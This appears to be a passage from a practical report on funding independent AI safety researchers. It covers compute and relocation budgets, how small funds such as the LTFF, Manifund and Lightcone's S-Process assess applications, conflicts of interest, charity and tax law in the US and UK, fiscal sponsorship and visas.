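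Together the two studies cost about $12,200, roughly a quarter of what a technical fellow at MATS could spend in three months at the maximum rate. Training uses up larger budgets. At $3 an hour, $16,000 would keep seven GPUs running continuously for a month, which is plenty for studying small models but very little for training a large one. Even in February 2023, the LTFF gave $11,300 for compute alone to someone who wanted to fine-tune language models (train existing models further) for an interpretability challenge.

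The funder should keep the compute budget separate from the stipend and pay only what the researcher spends. A researcher who could keep unspent compute money would lose income with every extra experiment and might stop before the result was solid.

A small funder can't buy every kind of model access that a project might need. A customer of a commercial model can read its answers but normally can't examine its internal activity, so the interpretability experiment above would not work on such a model. Access to unreleased models requires the company's permission. Anthropic's own fellows mostly use open models and publicly available services. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research after the Hugging Face breach, but an independent researcher can't count on a similar invitation. If a project depends on access that only the company can grant, the funder should see written permission before it starts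 paying the stipend.

### Whether to pay people to move

Relocation money covers travel, housing and a desk. Programmes pay for these because they think researchers learn a lot from the people around them. MATS strongly encourages fellows to attend in person because, it says, much of the value comes from daily contact with their cohort and others in the field. Constellation's research centre in Berkeley gets more than 300 visitors a week. In London, LASR and Pivotal fellows work at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that also houses Hobbhahn's Apollo Research. Some MATS fellows choose London because their mentor works there.

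A newcomer with no contacts probably gains the most. Someone who sits near experienced researchers can ask them questions that would feel too trivial for an email, and may hear about jobs before they are advertised. The Astra page quotes Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, who first worked with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo through the fellowship. There they began a scenario that became *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might develop, and they later co-founded the AI Futures Project. This is a good example, but Constellation chose it, and the three might have met anyway.

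Relocation mostly burdens people with ties elsewhere. A flight and a free room don't help fellows much if their partner can't leave a job or their child is in school. MATS says that many mentors are open to remote work, especially for fellows with family obligations, and decides case by case. It sometimes lets exceptionally strong candidates with other commitments work 20 hours a week for half the stipend. ERA also allows remote work in some cases but expects most fellows to work in Cambridge, and Constellation considers it only rarely for its strategy and governance fellows.

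MATS fellows who win an extension of six or 12 months get a higher stipend of $7,680 a month and can work from home if their mentor agrees. This suggests that MATS sees the first three months, when fellows work together in person, as the most valuable part. That seems right, because once people know their collaborators, they can do much of the work over calls and shared documents.

People who don't need a whole season in a hub have cheaper options. In late 2022 the LTFF gave $72,500 for stipends at AI Safety Camp Virtual, which brings people together in online teams. The fund also gave $12,321 for a four-month research visit and $1,600 for a trip to a conference and a city where many people in effective altruism live. Bryce Cai's week at Constellation is another example. A short visit lets a newcomer meet people without giving up a home.

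Low-cost residences reduce how much money researchers need. CEEALAR, in a former hotel in Blackpool in north-west England, gives people a cheap place to live while they study or do research. Residents also have company, which remote researchers often lack. But they will meet far fewer established researchers in Blackpool than in London or Berkeley, so a funder may have to pay for some train travel.

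### One budget in London and Blackpool

The budget below compares the two for the same researcher over six months. The person is single, already lives in Blackpool, owns a laptop and plans both of the studies costed above. The prices are assumptions that a funder should replace with real ones:

- A room with bills costs £1,200 a month in London and £550 in Blackpool. Food and household goods cost £400 and £350, and local transport £180 and £40. Other personal spending is £500 a month in both places.
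- The researcher sets aside 20% of the stipend for tax. The real figure depends on other income and on the legal form of the grant.
- A desk costs £400 a month in London and £100 in Blackpool, and software costs £50 a month in either.
- Moving to London and back costs £600. The researcher who stays in Blackpool makes two one-week visits to London at £900 each.
- Compute costs $12,200, which is about £9,200 at $1.33 to the pound.
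- The funder adds 10% to everything for surprises.

| Six months | London | Blackpool |
|---|---|---|
| Room and bills | £7,200 | £3,300 |
| Food and household goods | £2,400 | £2,100 |
| Local transport | £1,080 | £240 |
| Other personal spending | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Tax reserve | £3,420 | £2,160 |
| Stipend (sum of the rows above) | £17,100 | £10,800 |
| Desk | £2,400 | £600 |
| Moving there and back | £600 | £0 |
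| Two visits to London | £0 | £1,800 |
| Software | £300 | £300 |
| Compute | £9,200 | £9,200 |
| Contingency | £2,960 | £2,270 |
| Total | £32,560 | £24,970 |

London costs £7,590 more than Blackpool, an increase of about 30%. Without compute, which costs the same everywhere, the gap is about 50%. Moving therefore makes a bigger proportional difference to the grant for a theorist who needs no compute than for someone who runs expensive experiments. A free place in a residence such as CEEALAR would widen the gap further, because it would cover the Blackpool researcher's room, food and desk, which come to £6,000.

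The London stipend in this budget is modest at £2,850 a month before tax, while LASR pays about £5,000 and provides food. Under the 70% rule, an engineer who could earn £90,000 a year would get £31,500 for the six months. If the researcher had a child and needed an extra £1,000 a month for a larger flat and £1,500 for childcare, the six-month stipend would have to rise from £17,100 to £35,850 to leave the same amount for everything else. Few people in that position could accept a flat rate designed for a single person.

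With £100,000, a funder could support three researchers in London or four in Blackpool. If the researchers are newcomers who know nobody in the field, supporting three in London may well be better, at least for the first few months. Researchers who already have a mentor and regular collaborators have less to gain from moving, so the funder should usually let them stay where they are and support a fourth person.

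## Deciding whom to fund

A funder who can support three or four researchers will usually receive applications from many more. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF from February 2021, reports in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that the fund received 211 applications in 2020 and made 34 grants. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 and made 263. The success rate rose from 16% to 30%, but the managers had about four times as many applications to deal with.

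The fund's own report on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023 gives a higher acceptance rate of 37.4%. But the fund received about 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, or nearly 1,200 in total, and the 327 grants in the report are only about 28% of that. The fund therefore probably excluded some applications from the 37.4% figure, such as those that managers rejected at a glance or that applicants withdrew. Funders may count applications differently, so their acceptance rates may not be comparable.

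### One application's path through a small fund

Suppose a programmer asks a small fund for $60,000 to spend six months studying whether language models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Somebody at the fund first skims the application to decide whether it deserves a full assessment. If it is outside the fund's scope or has no recognisable plan, the fund can reject it within days. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a grantmaker who looks for the information that would let him reject an application fastest, so that weak applicants don't wait for nothing and he has more time for strong ones. A skim may favour people who write in the style the reader is used to, so a second person should occasionally reread a few of the rejections.

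If the programmer passes, one main evaluator takes over the application and judges how valuable the project would be if it went well, and how likely the programmer is to do it well. AI safety grantmakers seldom have good numbers for either. According to 80,000 Hours, they rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants.

The evaluator then talks to people who have worked with the programmer, or to a neutral expert, because applicants present themselves in the best light. Linchuan Zhang, an LTFF manager who posts on the forum as Linch, gives an example in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023). An academic applied for money to pursue a promising idea in a field that none of the managers knew. Zhang found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who told him that the supposedly new line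 of research was common.

References matter even more when the evaluator can't follow the work. Oliver Habryka recommended Vanessa Kosoy's two-year stipend although he had barely engaged with the core of her mathematical research and had found nobody who could explain it to him simply. He relied on good references and on her contributions to other discussions, which had impressed him. This was probably reasonable, but a mathematician whom none of Habryka's contacts knew would have found it much harder to get his recommendation.

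The evaluator then roughly compares costs and benefits. One LTFF manager guessed that he and his colleagues did explicit calculations for only 5% to 20% of grants. Another manager more often compared the request with a grant at the funding bar, one the fund considers only just worth making. Suppose that grant is $20,000 for three months' study. The programmer wants three times as much, so the evaluator asks whether three such grants would do more good. If they would, the fund should turn the programmer down, even if the project is good.

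Ordinary stipends are often close to the bar for funding. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) published fictionalised versions of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, and one was a six-month stipend to continue independent AI safety research. After FTX collapsed, the LTFF raised its bar so far that 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022 would no longer have qualified. A researcher who applied in 2023 could be rejected because of a shortage of money that had nothing to do with the proposal.

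Evaluators can also lower their estimate of a grant's cost-effectiveness to reflect specific doubts. Conjecture, an AI company, asked the LTFF for $72,827 to bring Japanese AI researchers together with alignment researchers for two days. Caleb Parikh liked the plan but had concerns about the company's leadership. He also suspected that Conjecture could have paid for the workshop itself, in which case the grant would in effect fund something less valuable. He treated the grant as a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been, and still recommended it. He didn't claim that the figure was reliable, but his colleagues could see from it how much weight he gave his doubts.

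Finally, a second person checks the decision. At the LTFF this was usually the chair, since only one manager looked at most applications. Bergal found that when she didn't fully trust the main evaluator, she couldn't trust the summary and had to read the whole application herself. A useful write-up for the programmer's case would therefore include what the referees said, the strongest reason against the grant and how the application compares with the bar. One commenter on her post suggested training junior evaluators to spot possible harms and letting them approve low-risk grants alone, so that senior people read only the risky ones. For small stipends, that would save a lot of time with little downside.

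### What went wrong at the LTFF

The LTFF's part-time managers generally worked between three and ten hours a week, and Bergal wrote that people worked less than the five hours the fund asked for. In mid-2023 there were nine managers, including five temporary guest managers. If each had worked five hours, they would have had 45 hours a week for about 17 new applications, or about two hours and 40 minutes per application. That time had to cover reading, calls with applicants and referees, discussion and administration.

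Replies came late as a result. The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was a reasonable 29 days, but the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days because a few applicants waited far longer. One person who applied at the end of April 2023 wrote about four months later that the fund had not answered two emails. When money ran short that year, the managers put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had met the fund's standard, and a commenter knew an applicant who had heard nothing about it.

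Bergal took much of the blame. She had replaced three fixed rounds a year with applications at any time, which gave the fund access to projects that other funders missed. But part-time managers could no longer set aside a few busy weeks for each round, and they had no boss to hold them to deadlines. The FTX collapse then brought more applications and made each decision harder. New managers came and went, and applications took more of Bergal's time when the managers were less experienced. Managers also stopped discussing grants with one another, and she wrote that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

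More worryingly, a former manager who commented on her post said that managers had so little time that they relied on their personal networks and other people's impressions, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. The fund found it easy to support effective altruists but was much less likely to notice promising people from elsewhere. Lack of time also pushed it towards individuals, since a new organisation with a large budget takes longer to assess. This is one insider's impression, and the fund published no comparison of success rates for known and unknown applicants. But the account is plausible, given that managers had under three hours for each decision.

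The charity SoGive tried a different division of labour in a grants programme with 26 applicants and about $300,000. Junior staff joined the calls, took notes and gave opinions. People with some experience reviewed the applications and interviewed applicants, and experts came in only at key moments. Senior people rarely wanted to revive an application that a junior person wanted to reject. SoGive was also able to give feedback to everyone who applied. An EA Funds manager doubted that this would work for the LTFF's roughly 1,000 applications a year. It may not, but a funder who supports a handful of researchers has a workload much closer to SoGive's.

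### Applicants whom other funders have rejected

Small funders also face adverse selection. Many of their applicants have already been rejected by better-known funders, who never disclosed their reasons.

If a small funder's applicants have already been rejected by a large fund, a larger share of its grants can go to poor projects even if it judges applications equally well. In an invented example, 100 people apply to the large fund, and 30 of them have good projects. The fund accepts 24 of those 30 and seven of the other 70. The 69 people it rejects then apply to the small funder, but only six of them have good projects. If the small funder judges just as well, it will accept about five of the six good projects and about six of the 63 poor ones. More than half of its grants will go to poor projects, compared with less than a quarter of the large fund's. A large fund that runs out of money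 will leave more good projects for other funders.

The large fund could help by publishing its reasons, but Linch explains why it usually doesn't. Some of what managers learn is confidential. Write-ups take time and can look like an attack on someone with less power. If one fund published its subjective verdicts, others might copy them without checking, and good applicants might not apply for fear of a public rejection.

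Linch's anonymised examples show what a second funder may not know. One applicant had received an earlier research grant but produced no results and gave no explanation. In other cases, the fund managers found credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. More often, an earlier grant had produced mediocre work. Several donors told one of his colleagues that they had funded a project because they were sure the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) would, and they could do it faster. The LTFF had already rejected some of those projects.

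Linch also describes a case in which caution was a mistake. He was still looking into some minor worries about an applicant when another funder paid for the project, apparently without the same checks. He later followed up and was fairly sure none of them had come true. A funder who automatically rejects whatever others have rejected will repeat such mistakes.

The obvious remedy is for funders to talk to one another. Scott Alexander, who runs his own small grants programme, suggested a private channel where they could ask about an applicant. The LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been sharing information fairly regularly for about a year, but Parikh said that data protection made this difficult for most applications. Another commenter objected that a private channel is worse for applicants than a public statement, because a bad opinion can spread among funders without the applicant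 knowing. Linch responded that funders should limit what they pass on. He would share well-founded concerns about character and expert opinions in fields the other funder doesn't know, but not the fact that a proposal had fallen below his own fund's bar or anything an applicant had told him in confidence, such as a family tragedy.

Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform for funding projects, thought such checks were worthwhile mainly for grants above $50,000. Manifund had consulted other funders on two of its first 20 or so grants. He compared such funding to investing in very young companies, where one huge success can make up for 99 failures. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, replied that an investor can lose only the investment, but a bad grantee can also do harm, for instance by putting people off with aggressive public outreach.

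Chen answered with two made-up examples. If one project in 100 does 1,000 units of good and four do 100 units of harm each, funding all 100 does a net 600 units of good. If two do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding all 100 does a net 1,000 units of harm. A programmer who studies at home for three months can do very little harm, so Chen's approach suits most career-transition grants. It is much less suitable for public campaigns or research with dangerous applications.

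A small funder's application form should ask where else the applicant has applied, what happened, and whether the funder may contact those organisations. If nobody else has seen the project, the funder has less reason to worry about adverse selection.

### Regranting through Manifund

Regranting bypasses the central queue by giving chosen individuals their own budgets, from which they can make grants at their discretion. Manifund's 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million by mid-2026, according to its *Where regrantors give*. The average grant was about $15,400, well under half the LTFF's average.

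Some of the grants are small. Ryan Kidd gave $502 so that a researcher could travel from China to a conference. Marius Hobbhahn, now a regrantor himself, made two $10,000 grants for three months' full-time work on Inspect, a software package for testing AI models. Joel Becker gave $32,000 for a three-month career transition. A regrantor who knows the subject can decide on grants like these almost immediately.

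Even so, more than half of the $2 million that regrantors gave between spring 2025 and June 2026 went to eight projects, most of them run by organisations. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors. Hobbhahn gave $25,000, about half of what he had left, to Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organisation, though he noted that he had meant the money for individuals who study whether AI systems secretly pursue their own aims. People with small budgets and little time apparently also find it easier to back an organisation they know.

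Neel Nanda, the regrantor who gave Forethought $200,000, had asked it to apply. He also gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship and addressed the risk of adverse selection. He thought the fellowship fell into a gap between existing funders, so its lack of money was not evidence against it.

The main disadvantage for applicants is that no regrantor has to answer them. LTFF managers had to review every application, while a regrantor can choose when to look and whom to fund. Bergal considered turning the LTFF into a group of regrantors and expected that they would miss some of the good applicants who had come in through the application form. In 2023 somebody at Manifund told a commenter on her post that it was easy to find people who wanted to be regrantors and harder to get them to give the money away. Regrantors spent about 95% of their budget in the latest cycle, so Manifund seems to have largely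 solved that problem.

### The S-Process, step by step

Regrantors work alone, so two of them may each wait for the other to fund a project. The S-Process coordinates funding decisions by having funders rank evaluators and projects, then using software to split the cost of projects that several funders want. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, has used it for years. In the version that SFF (2023) described, each evaluator states how valuable another dollar would be to each project, and an algorithm has the evaluators take turns allocating money to whatever they value most.

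Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, explains how the new platform runs its own version:

1. The applicant describes the work, the use of the money, the people involved and the practical details, and can edit the application at any time. Staff read it on arrival, rate it from one to five stars and run software that estimates whether an AI wrote it.
2. Evaluators put projects in the order in which they would fund them and set an amount for each. They can ignore subjects they don't know.
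3. Funders rank the evaluators in the same way, according to whose judgement they trust. They can also rank projects directly.
4. The software works out who pays for what. If several funders or evaluators want the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets.
5. Funders look at the result and can change their amounts. If one does, the others get a chance to respond, and the round ends only when everyone approves.
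6. Funders then have two months to send the money. Lightcone bars any who don't from future rounds.

A funder who already trusts an evaluator can finish in two or three hours. Habryka recommends about ten hours for funders who need to get to know the evaluators, and 50 for those who want to choose projects themselves. Evaluators need at least 60 to 80 hours for their first round and 20 to 30 for each later round.

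For example, suppose one funder has $10 million to give away and another has $5 million. The first wants to support a project up to $100,000 and the second up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. If both funders rely on evaluators, Lightcone's usual 5% in fees is added to these amounts.

| | Funder with $10 million | Funder with $5 million | Total |
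|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | $66,667 | $33,333 | $100,000 |
| Next $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Evaluators' fee (2%) | $1,333 | $1,667 | $3,000 |
| Platform fee (3%) | $2,000 | $2,500 | $4,500 |
| Total | $70,000 | $87,500 | $157,500 |

Before fees, the richer funder pays about $66,700 and the poorer one pays about $83,300 because it is keener on the project. The calculation assumes that neither funder runs out of money on higher-ranked projects.

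Funders could try to exploit the rule. If the richer funder pretended not to care about the project, the other would pay the full $150,000. All funders and evaluators can see each evaluator's rankings by default, so they could notice a sudden loss of interest in a popular project. But the software can't distinguish a tactical change from a genuine one, so the process depends on a fair amount of trust.

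Applicants who can't wait for the end of a round may get a direct grant, which works like regranting. A funder gives someone a budget for immediate grants, and the next round repays the budget for the projects it funds. If that person advances a project $10,000 and the round then awards it $150,000, the first $10,000 goes back into the budget and the project receives the other $140,000. If the round awards the project nothing, the budget shrinks by $10,000, though funders can choose to refund part of that if the project came close to being funded.

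The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a similar arrangement called speculation grants. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, these exceeded the final recommendations for the same projects by a total of $590,000 in the 2025 round. That is about 9% of the roughly $6.7 million SFF had already paid out in speculation grants. By the evaluators' later judgement, the quick decisions were rarely far too generous. In 2026 SFF still required applicants to have a speculation grant to be guaranteed consideration in the main round. Lightcone dropped that requirement, which should help people who don't know anyone with a budget for early grants.

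### Lightcone's first round

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn had offered $10 million if others matched it. Dustin Moskovitz had offered about $5 million, and two anonymous donors at least $5 million between them. The LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some LTFF managers continue to make grants, planned to give about $2 million each. If everyone kept to these amounts, Tallinn would pay around 40% of the cost of any project they all wanted to fund.

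Applications closed on 23 August 2026, and Habryka planned to announce the recommendations by about 23 October. Lightcone doesn't appear to have published a list of recipients, so outsiders can't yet tell how much of the money reached individuals or whether unknown applicants did well. Habryka told applicants to expect payment within a month of the announcement, but funders had two months to send the money. A researcher recommended in this round may therefore want to wait for the transfer before giving notice at work.

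People who applied after the August deadline should hear by about 23 January 2027. When a commenter complained that the process was slow, Habryka replied that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027 and cut the average wait to two or three weeks. Eventually he wants most successful applicants to receive some of their money through direct grants within one or two weeks. That would be much faster than the LTFF's median wait, but the LTFF also struggled to keep up as applications increased.

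### More grantmakers or better judgement?

Staff at Coefficient Giving think the main problem is a shortage of grantmakers. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, argues that when it hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have given away usually sit unspent for another year. A rough estimate from March 2026 is that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff investigate AI safety grants worldwide. 80,000 Hours agrees that the field needs dozens more, but discloses in its guide that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and the guide author's former employer.

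In one example from the guide, Coefficient Giving gave two researchers who were leaving a major AI company seed money for a new organisation. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them, because both had other offers. A slow decision can just as easily lose an independent researcher who has two months of savings and a job offer that expires within days.

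Parikh wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that hours matter less than deep judgement, especially the confidence to back promising ideas that others overlook or consider beneath them.

SFF's 2025 round supports his view. Two groups of evaluators each recommended grants totaling about $14 million to $15 million from largely the same applications. One group recommended $12,000 for PIBBSS, which studies intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems, and the other recommended $1,002,000. For MATS, the first group recommended $289,000 and the second recommended nothing. Some gaps may reflect who read which application, or an expectation that another funder would pay. But they are so large that another 30 hours of reading per evaluator probably would not have closed them.

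The LTFF's experience supports both sides. Applicants waited because managers had too little time, but hiring people Bergal trusted less gave her more work. Coefficient Giving also regularly hires fewer grantmakers in a round than it planned. Part of the shortage of grantmakers therefore comes from funders' high hiring standards.

The two sides also have different grants in mind. A fund that makes a mistake on a $30,000 stipend loses $30,000, but if it takes three months to decide, it may lose the applicant. Funders of small stipends mostly need more staff time, which they can get by training junior staff and checking the riskier decisions those staff make. A funder who wants to put $10 million into an unfamiliar research agenda has more reason to worry about judgement, and should look for someone who understands the subject well before hiring more people who don't.

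### When evaluators know the applicants

Evaluators know the most about people they have worked with, but those relationships often create conflicts of interest too. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, Lightspeed Grants, an earlier programme from Habryka's organisation, chose about five evaluators partly because their networks included applicants and referees. Such evaluators can check references quickly, but they will often be judging their friends.

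In the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), two of the six evaluators on the main panel were Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who both help to lead MIRI. SFF recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, of which only $46,000 came from their panel and the rest from a separate panel of three. These figures give no sign that the two men favoured their employer. But SFF didn't say in its announcement whether they stepped aside, so rejected applicants have to trust that they didn't favour MIRI.

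Manifund publishes regrantors' reasons next to their grants, which makes some conflicts of interest easier to see. When Lauren Mangla gave Lightcone Infrastructure $50,000, she disclosed that her employer had been working with it. Judging by its title, Nanda's $19,000 grant for "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning" seems to have funded work by fellows he mentors. If so, he may well have been both the best-informed person to judge the project and the person with the most reason to want it to succeed.

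Lightcone Commons relies on funders to deal with conflicts of interest. Funders can read most of the evaluations and stop following any evaluator who looks biased, but applicants can't see the evaluations. Habryka puts no restrictions on the organisations that evaluators may recommend, and no funder or evaluator can veto another's choice. He selects all the evaluators except those whom funders bring in, and he is one of them. He also runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which depends on donations. SFF recommended $1.3 million for it in 2025. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky are evaluators too.

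The evaluators' fee gives them no reason to prefer a friend's project, because someone who directs $2 million earns $40,000 whichever projects receive the money. But it gives them a reason to please the richest funders, and perhaps to recommend spending money that a funder would do better to keep.

Refusing all grants that involve a conflict of interest would be simple, but it would exclude good applicants. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that Alexander's programme received 654 applications and funded 42. The programme couldn't fund some good ideas because of "complicated conflicts of interest". In a field as small as AI safety, a strict ban would most affect people who have worked with many others.

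A small fund can use a milder rule. Evaluators should have no part in decisions about partners, relatives, housemates, employers or people they supervise. They can give information about friends and former colleagues, but someone else should decide, and the fund should record the connection. If everyone at the fund knows the applicant, it can pay an outside researcher for an afternoon to read the application and call a referee whom the applicant didn't choose.

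## Paying individuals lawfully and across borders

A charity gets tax relief because it may spend its money only on charitable purposes. Another charity that receives a grant from it has the same duty, but an individual researcher does not, so the charity has to make sure that the researcher does the funded work.

Researchers spend most of a stipend on rent and food, which are private benefits. In *Making grants to charities and other organisations*, the Charity Commission for England and Wales allows "incidental" personal benefit, meaning a necessary result or by-product of carrying out the charity's purposes. The guidance is about grants to organisations, but the same idea helps to justify a stipend, since nobody can do six months' research without money to live on. The Scottish regulator, OSCR, warns in *Private benefit* (2025) that an organisation set up mainly to benefit particular people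 is unlikely to qualify as a charity.

### The American rules

US law distinguishes private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, from public charities, which usually have many donors. According to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in *IRC 4945 -- Grants to Individuals*, many foundations before 1969 paid individuals without enough control over how they spent the money or a way to recover it if they misused it. Congress responded with section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code, which taxes foundations on such payments.

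Section 4945(g) lets a foundation avoid the tax on grants for travel, study or similar purposes. According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*, the foundation must choose recipients on an objective and non-discriminatory basis, through a procedure the IRS has approved in advance. The grant must also be a scholarship or fellowship for study at an educational institution, a prize, or a payment to achieve a specific objective, produce a report or improve a skill. Six months of independent research would normally fit the last category.

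The foundation applies on Form 8940. It has to show that its selection is objective, that its procedure should lead recipients to do the funded work, and that it will check whether they did. The group it chooses from must be large enough to count as a charitable class, and the people choosing must not stand to gain from the result. The IRS approves the whole system, so one approval also covers later programmes with much the same procedures. Under a 1981 ruling, a foundation that gets no reply within 45 days can treat its procedure as approved. If the IRS later objects, the remaining instalments of existing fixed-sum grants are not taxed, but renewals are.

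The penalties are high enough to deter a small foundation. At IRS rates, a foundation that paid an unapproved $60,000 stipend would owe an initial 20%, or $12,000. A manager who agreed to the payment knowingly and without good reason could owe another 5%, or $3,000. If the foundation then failed to correct the mistake in time, it would owe a further $60,000, and a manager who refused to help correct it could owe $20,000.

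A public charity doesn't need this approval. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 56-304* (1956) allows it to pay individuals "on a true charitable basis", but the charity should record each recipient's name and address, the amount, the purpose, how it chose the person, and any relationship between the recipient and its officers or major donors. A small AI safety fund should be especially careful to record these relationships, because its managers and donors will know many of the applicants.

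A charity can lose its tax exemption if it keeps poor records. The organisation in the IRS's *Determination Letter 202340019* (2023) lacked the applications, award letters and follow-up reports that would have shown its grants were charitable, and it had also made improper payments to insiders.

### The British rules

The main British control is a tax charge after the charity has spent the money. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, explains in the April 2026 version of its *Annex ii* that a charity loses tax exemption on an amount of income equal to its non-charitable spending. If a charity with £100,000 of exempt income spends £20,000 on something non-charitable, only £80,000 stays exempt.

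When a charity sends money abroad, including to individuals, it must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient uses the money for charitable purposes, and keep evidence of those steps. HMRC may ask who received the money, how the trustees reached their decision, what written assurances they obtained and how they followed up.

Larger payments require more evidence. For a £500 gift to a foreign church whose pastor the trustees know, a thank-you note on headed paper is enough. For a £250,000 school building, HMRC expects staged payments, regular reviews and a right to reclaim the money. A £20,000 stipend falls in between, so a written agreement, a progress report and a final report seem sensible. Trustees should check the current text, because HMRC's *Detailed tax guidance for charities* (2013), last updated on 20 October 2026, records a new section on paying individual beneficiaries.

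### Intermediaries and fiscal sponsors

A US foundation without an approved procedure can give to a public charity that selects researchers itself. The IRS doesn't count this as a grant to an individual if the foundation names nobody and has no agreement, even an oral one, that lets it influence the choice. The foundation may have a good idea of who will benefit, as long as the charity chooses independently. Open Philanthropy's recommended grant to MIRI had this basic structure, since MIRI was to choose the people. A foundation that wants to support one particular researcher can't use this method.

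In that case, it can help to use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for a person or project without charitable status. The Council on Foundations' *FAQ* says that a foundation can treat a grant to a sponsor like any other grant to a public charity, but must check that the sponsor isn't "simply a conduit". The sponsor needs real control over the money. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* describes an arrangement in which the sponsor holds the funds, provides contracts, files the returns and checks that the spending is charitable.

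Ashgro specialises in AI safety and works with projects in most countries. According to Ashgro's *FAQs*, the project legally becomes part of Ashgro, and its leader becomes an Ashgro employee. The fee is typically 5% to 10%, or $3,000 to $6,000 on a $60,000 grant. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) gives 10% to 15% as the usual price of full administrative support and 4% to 9% for a lighter service, so Ashgro is fairly cheap for what it provides. It can't support election candidates and can do only limited work to influence legislation, but non-partisan policy research is allowed.

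Sponsorship can also give a new organisation time to set up its own legal entity. In 2023, the research charity Rethink Priorities sponsored several projects, including Marius Hobbhahn's Apollo Research. OpenGrants' *Eligibility and Organizational Readiness* advises negotiating the exit clause before the fee. Founders who expect to leave but don't do this may find that the sponsor owns the project's name or controls its remaining money.

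### Contracts and private money

A donor who doesn't need tax relief can pay a researcher from a private bank account, or have a company sign a contract for the work, without having to show that the payment is charitable. If tax relief is worth 35% to the donor, a $60,000 payment costs $39,000 after tax when made through a charity and the full $60,000 when made privately.

Donors can't use this route for money they have already put into a foundation or donor-advised fund. Ashgro notes that such funders commonly require the recipient to be a public charity. If Anthropic's employees give away much of their wealth through donor-advised funds, researchers without a charity or sponsor will have difficulty receiving it.

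*Lightcone Commons* uses separate legal entities for different kinds of money. Its nonprofit receives charitable donations and makes grants, and its limited liability company signs contracts with recipients that are not registered charities. When an individual applies, Lightcone decides whether the work is charitable and, if it is, provides fiscal sponsorship. If it isn't, the applicant can still get money from funders who aren't restricted to charitable grants.

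The platform's 3% fee covers both services, and funders pay it even if they send the money themselves. Ashgro charges more, but it also takes on the duties of an employer. Lightcone can refuse to handle a grant, and a funder who still wants to make it would then have to pay directly.

### Tax and missing benefits

Researchers normally have to pay income tax on a stipend. The US exemption for scholarships covers only people studying for a degree, so it may apply to money for a master's student's tuition but not to money for an independent researcher's rent.

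The total tax depends on what the payment is for. An American who receives a grant to pursue their own project usually owes income tax but not the payroll taxes that fund Social Security and Medicare. If the money is a fee for services, the researcher is self-employed and pays both the worker's and the employer's share of those taxes. An employee of a fiscal sponsor pays only the worker's share directly, but the employer's share probably comes out of the same grant. The wording of the agreement alone doesn't determine which rules apply, so the researcher should ask a tax adviser before signing.

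The table compares the three for a single person who receives $60,000 over a year. It uses simplified federal rates and ignores state tax:

- Income tax is 12% of everything above $16,000.
- Self-employment tax is about $8,480, half of which the researcher can deduct before working out income tax.
- Employer and employee each pay payroll tax of 7.65% of the salary.
- The sponsor charges 10%.

| | Grant | Service contract | Salary through a sponsor |
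|---|---|---|---|
| Money from the funder | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Sponsor's fee | $0 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $0 | $0 | $3,840 |
| Researcher's payroll or self-employment tax | $0 | $8,480 | $3,840 |
| Income tax | $5,280 | $4,770 | $4,100 |
| Take-home pay | $54,720 | $46,750 | $42,220 |

An ordinary employee with a $60,000 salary would take home about $50,130 on the same assumptions. The person with the grant would keep $54,720, or $48,720 after paying $500 a month for health insurance. The employee's company would probably pay much of the employee's insurance and might also contribute to a pension. The sponsored researcher has the least cash, but may be able to get insurance and sick pay if the grant is large enough to cover them.

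Nobody withholds tax from the grant or the contract fee, so a researcher who receives the $60,000 in January has to set aside $5,280 or $13,250 for tax, usually paid in instalments during the year. A researcher who spends the whole sum can end up in debt even if the project succeeds. In Britain the National Health Service makes private health insurance less important, but a stipend still doesn't include an employer's pension contributions or sick pay.

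Even if the stipend continues, a researcher who falls ill loses working time while the grant's end date stays the same. A funder can address this at little cost by agreeing in advance to extend the grant by a month or two if the recipient becomes seriously ill.

### Visas

A stipend doesn't give a researcher the right to live or work in a country, even if the funder calls it a fellowship. An award letter may help show that applicants can support themselves, but many work visas require an employer or an approved sponsor, and independent researchers often have neither.

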